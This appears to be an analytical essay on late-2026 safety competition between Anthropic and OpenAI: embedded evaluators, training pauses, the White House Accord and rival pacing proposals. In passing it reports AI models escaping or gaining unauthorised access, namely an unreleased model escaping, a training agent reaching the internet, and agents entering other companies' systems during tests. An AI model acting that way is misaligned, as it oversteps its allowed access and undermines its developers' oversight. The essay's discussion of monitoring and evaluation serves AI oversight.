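| 12 September | Amodei promises embedded evaluators, and Altman does the same | Anthropic | Altman was answering Anthropic |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training and evaluating its strongest models, which lasts until 1 October | OpenAI | No rival to name |
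| 29 September | Developers sign the White House Accord | The government | – |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access | Anthropic | Its own promise and the Accord |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors | Anthropic | The Accord, but not Altman's promise |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss | OpenAI | No rival to name |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next training run by at least six weeks and starts a 14-day waiting period | OpenAI on pauses, Anthropic on the waiting period | OpenAI, but for its risk assessments |
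| 30 November | OpenAI proposes two principles for the industry | Anthropic by a few hours, though OpenAI had published the main idea on 22 November | It takes up Amodei's argument |
| 31 December | Deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors | The government | – |

### What the evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer instead of testing its finished models from outside. Amodei wants them because, although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked this out as the most important sentence in Amodei's September essay.

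Testing a model just before release can also miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Amodei's plan would therefore let evaluators examine training as well as finished models. It would also let them check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

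Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

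METR wrote its earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under tighter terms. It based the review entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but removed nothing. For its two November reports, METR saw extensive other data that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic could redact anything non-public and redacted heavily, but METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

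Deeper access therefore left evaluators better informed, but readers had to take more of their reports on trust. METR started that work before Anthropic announced the new terms, so it doesn't show how the narrower redaction rule will operate.

OpenAI chose four organizations. The table compares two of them with METR's team at Anthropic, drawing on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

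| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and duration** | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts |
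| **What the company can keep out** | Material in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| **What evaluators can say about limits** | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which access they requested and whether OpenAI granted it |

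Of the other two, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

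These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most serious. The model that escaped in the summer was unreleased, and if Transluce finds a problem in such a model, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

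OpenAI's programme has some advantages. Its four organizations use different methods and may notice things that one would miss. Anthropic also works with more than one, however, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still come closer to Altman's promise.

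### Why OpenAI followed

Altman's promise to give outsiders employee-level access is the clearest case of imitation between the two companies. Mowshowitz describes it as a response to Anthropic's pledge. Altman made it the same day, about the same unusual practice and in nearly the same words. He would very likely not have made it that Saturday if Amodei had published nothing.

The influence took only a few hours, so it cannot have worked through Amodei's favourite mechanism, in which recruits tell a rival why they turned it down. Altman more likely saw that OpenAI would look careless next to Anthropic while the public was paying attention. This is still a race to the top, but it may depend on public alarm, and it may lead companies to make promises more readily than to do the work of keeping them.

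By November, OpenAI was giving a different reason. It presented *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that developers signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to Anthropic's summary, the developers agreed to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This commitment is looser than employee-level access and so easier to meet. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's silence about the September promise as a sign that the company is backing away from it.

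OpenAI may have had a legal reason not to name Anthropic. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). After that, a lawyer would have advised OpenAI to say that it was following the White House and not a competitor. The omission is therefore weaker evidence against imitation than it would normally be.

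Anthropic may also have influenced the Accord, which came 17 days after Amodei's essay. He says the essay "advocated similar steps across the industry". If officials took the idea from him, OpenAI was following Anthropic even when it cited the government. If they had been working on the Accord since the summer's accidents, it was a separate cause. The later deadline is easier to rule out as a cause, because OpenAI had signed its agreements by mid-November. The White House announced on 3 December that six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

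Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with that deadline are Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. If these four hire auditors in the last days of December, government pressure will be the obvious explanation. Karpf notes that Elon Musk of SpaceX, like Altman, responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, but their approval did not commit either of them to anything.

The accidents are the strongest rival explanation, because they gave every developer a reason to let outsiders look at models during training. Altman called the escape in July OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Apollo wrote on 29 September that it had spent the previous couple of months taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it had probably started before Amodei's essay. METR had already been working at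 Anthropic for several weeks when Amodei made his promise, so the promise required less of Anthropic than it seemed to.

I think the accidents and the evaluators' own efforts would have brought some outsiders into OpenAI by early 2027 even without Anthropic's example. That example probably brought them in sooner, and it gave critics a standard for judging the result. Without the phrase "employee-level access", few people would have noticed what OpenAI's agreements leave out.

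### Pauses, and influence in the other direction

Anthropic's example cannot explain OpenAI's pauses. The first came before Amodei's essay, and the second followed another accident. On 20 September, an agent in training got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI announced the pause five days later. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. OpenAI also abandoned that training run and planned to start again with stronger measures against such behaviour. ChatGPT and the developer service stayed available, so the pause took time from research without reducing sales.

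Government pressure doesn't explain the pauses well either. Some lawmakers wanted developers to slow down, but Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the federal government was asking for auditors rather than less training.

Anthropic acted more gradually. 北京商报 reports that after its own incidents, the company transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze part of its reinforcement learning setup and stopped non-essential training. It took a bigger step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks to meet its safety standards. The Chinese edition of the technology site InfoQ adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety, planned to move more than 100 others, and had held back the release of some models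 and the full internal use of another.

Anthropic delayed a training run nine months after withdrawing its general promise to pause, so no commitment of its own required the delay. But outsiders don't know when the run would otherwise have started. If Anthropic already expected new computing clusters to arrive late, for example, the delay could have slowed its work very little. METR's team may be able to check this, which shows why a promise to slow down is worth more when there are evaluators inside the company.

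OpenAI influenced Anthropic in at least two ways. First, Amodei gave OpenAI's accident, the Hugging Face incident, as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. A company can learn from a rival's failure without either one setting a good example, but the rival has to disclose the failure, as OpenAI did by publishing an account of the incident.

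The second concerns a safety practice. In November, Amodei proposed that developers assess the risks every time they start training a new model or using one internally. According to InfoQ, he acknowledged in a footnote to his essay that OpenAI had been doing this since the summer. The footnote shows that Anthropic knew of OpenAI's practice and considered it good, but not that Anthropic would have proposed something else without OpenAI's example. Anthropic still gave credit more openly than OpenAI did for its evaluators.

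Developers have not fully matched some of each other's steps. OpenAI published its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Anthropic had just had this kind of information about the pace of progress removed from METR's reports. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted this one, which is less detailed and of a different kind. I know of no developer that has copied Anthropic's waiting period, though none has had more than a few days to do so.

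### Alarm inside and outside the companies

Public alarm rose sharply in September, partly because the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Amodei describes a pressure that arises when people choose Anthropic because it is more careful. Coxon instead left because Anthropic was not careful enough, and such a resignation puts pressure on the leading company as well as its rivals.

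Senior people at both companies signed the employees' July letter asking for a common pace, and Amodei borrowed its title for his essays. The idea of pacing therefore had support at the top of both companies before either chief executive proposed a plan, and neither company had to get it from the other.

Customers' reactions are harder to judge. InfoQ quotes many replies to the two announcements of 30 November, most of them hostile. One commenter hoped that Google would crush both companies, and others dismissed the measures as safety theatre. People who write such replies are not typical customers, but if many paying users feel the same way, the company that slows down least will have a commercial advantage.

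Fear of faster progress could also have motivated both companies. It was Amodei's other reason for slowing down, and METR's November findings supported it. In the post that presented OpenAI's loss figures, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that many breakthroughs in pretraining might arrive as early as 2027. This fear would explain why both companies wanted limits on the whole field at about the same time. It is a poor explanation for involving outside evaluators, because a company worried only about speed would have had no particular reason to offer them laptops.

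### Two proposals for pacing development

Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman answered the September calls for pacing by backing independent auditors and shared standards, while insisting that pacing does not mean stopping. Amodei had said much the same, but by the end of November the two men wanted to limit different things.

**Anthropic wants to limit how fast AI improves AI.** Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and capability thresholds that developers may not pass without adequate safeguards. Under the limit on recursive self-improvement, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with a 14-day restriction that still allows safety research.

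Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and needs each one to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 16%, to 104 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 67% to 100%. The 90-day cycle is invented, and the real effect would be smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If AI shortened the cycle to 20 days, the 14-day wait would lengthen it by 70%. The 14-day wait would therefore slow development only a little now, but much more if self-improvement became very fast, which is the case Amodei wants to prevent.

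In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence can exceed human capabilities. The limit could rise as safety research improves. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, presents the proposal as an agreement for AI companies to make among themselves. The reasoning is that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned.

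Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the second principle could stop a model if an independent body judged the safeguards. But a limit restricts nobody if it has no number and nobody judges whether a model has exceeded it. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on the same prediction errors as pretraining loss. By OpenAI's figures, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and later below 0.8. Companies would have to agree on a set of texts that none of them trains on, and the score does not directly measure whether a model is dangerous.

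The proposals also conflict over automated AI research. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, OpenAI listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals. Anthropic's waiting period would slow this kind of work.

Neither proposal appears to be a copy of the other. OpenAI published its principles a few hours after Amodei's November essay, but Pachocki had suggested eight days earlier that companies promise not to pass agreed thresholds until their monitoring was good enough. Amodei's essay could therefore have affected the timing of OpenAI's announcement, but not its central idea. Amodei's September call for limits on the pace of progress could have influenced Pachocki, but Pachocki had already signed the July letter by then.

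Both companies also have something to gain. InfoQ quotes David Sacks, formerly responsible for White House AI policy, accusing Anthropic of trying to burden smaller competitors. He says its lobbyists circulated a draft law covering any model trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what he believes frontier models use. Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that his estimate is too high for most recent Claude models, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for each model would miss most of them. His worry about small companies that adapt open models is more reasonable, because the draft adds the operations used to train the original model to those the company uses itself.

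### Telling imitation from a common cause

Several people outside OpenAI already know things that would help:

- **The evaluators** know when OpenAI first approached them. If talks about embedding staff began in August, Altman's promise mostly announced something that was already under way. If they began the week after 12 September, Anthropic's example deserves much more credit.
- **White House officials** know where the Accord's wording on evaluators came from. Dated drafts would show whether it was there before Amodei's essay.
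- **METR** works with both companies and could establish when Anthropic decided to delay its training run, and whether the memos behind that decision discuss OpenAI's pauses or only Anthropic's own incidents.

OpenAI's internal messages from 12 September would be even more informative, especially if they show who narrowed "employee-level" access to the November terms, and why. A legal or security objection would suggest that OpenAI wanted to match Anthropic but found it difficult. If nobody tried to negotiate broader terms, the promise was probably for show.

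Before mentioning Anthropic, interviewers should ask OpenAI's staff what changed their plans that month. They should also speak to people at Google and Meta. Both companies had agents get into other companies' systems during tests, and both face the December deadline, but neither company's chief executive publicly matched Amodei's promise on the day he made it. If Google and Meta still give evaluators access like METR's at Anthropic, the accidents and government pressure are probably enough to make a company do so. If they instead hire auditors who read documents and leave, Altman's public promise to match Anthropic probably made a difference at OpenAI.

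The planned follow-up with Transluce is another good test. By early 2027, OpenAI will have met the Accord's deadline, and public alarm may have faded. If OpenAI then lets Transluce publish findings on internal-only models, and there has been no new accident or rule, competition with Anthropic will be a much more convincing explanation than it is now.
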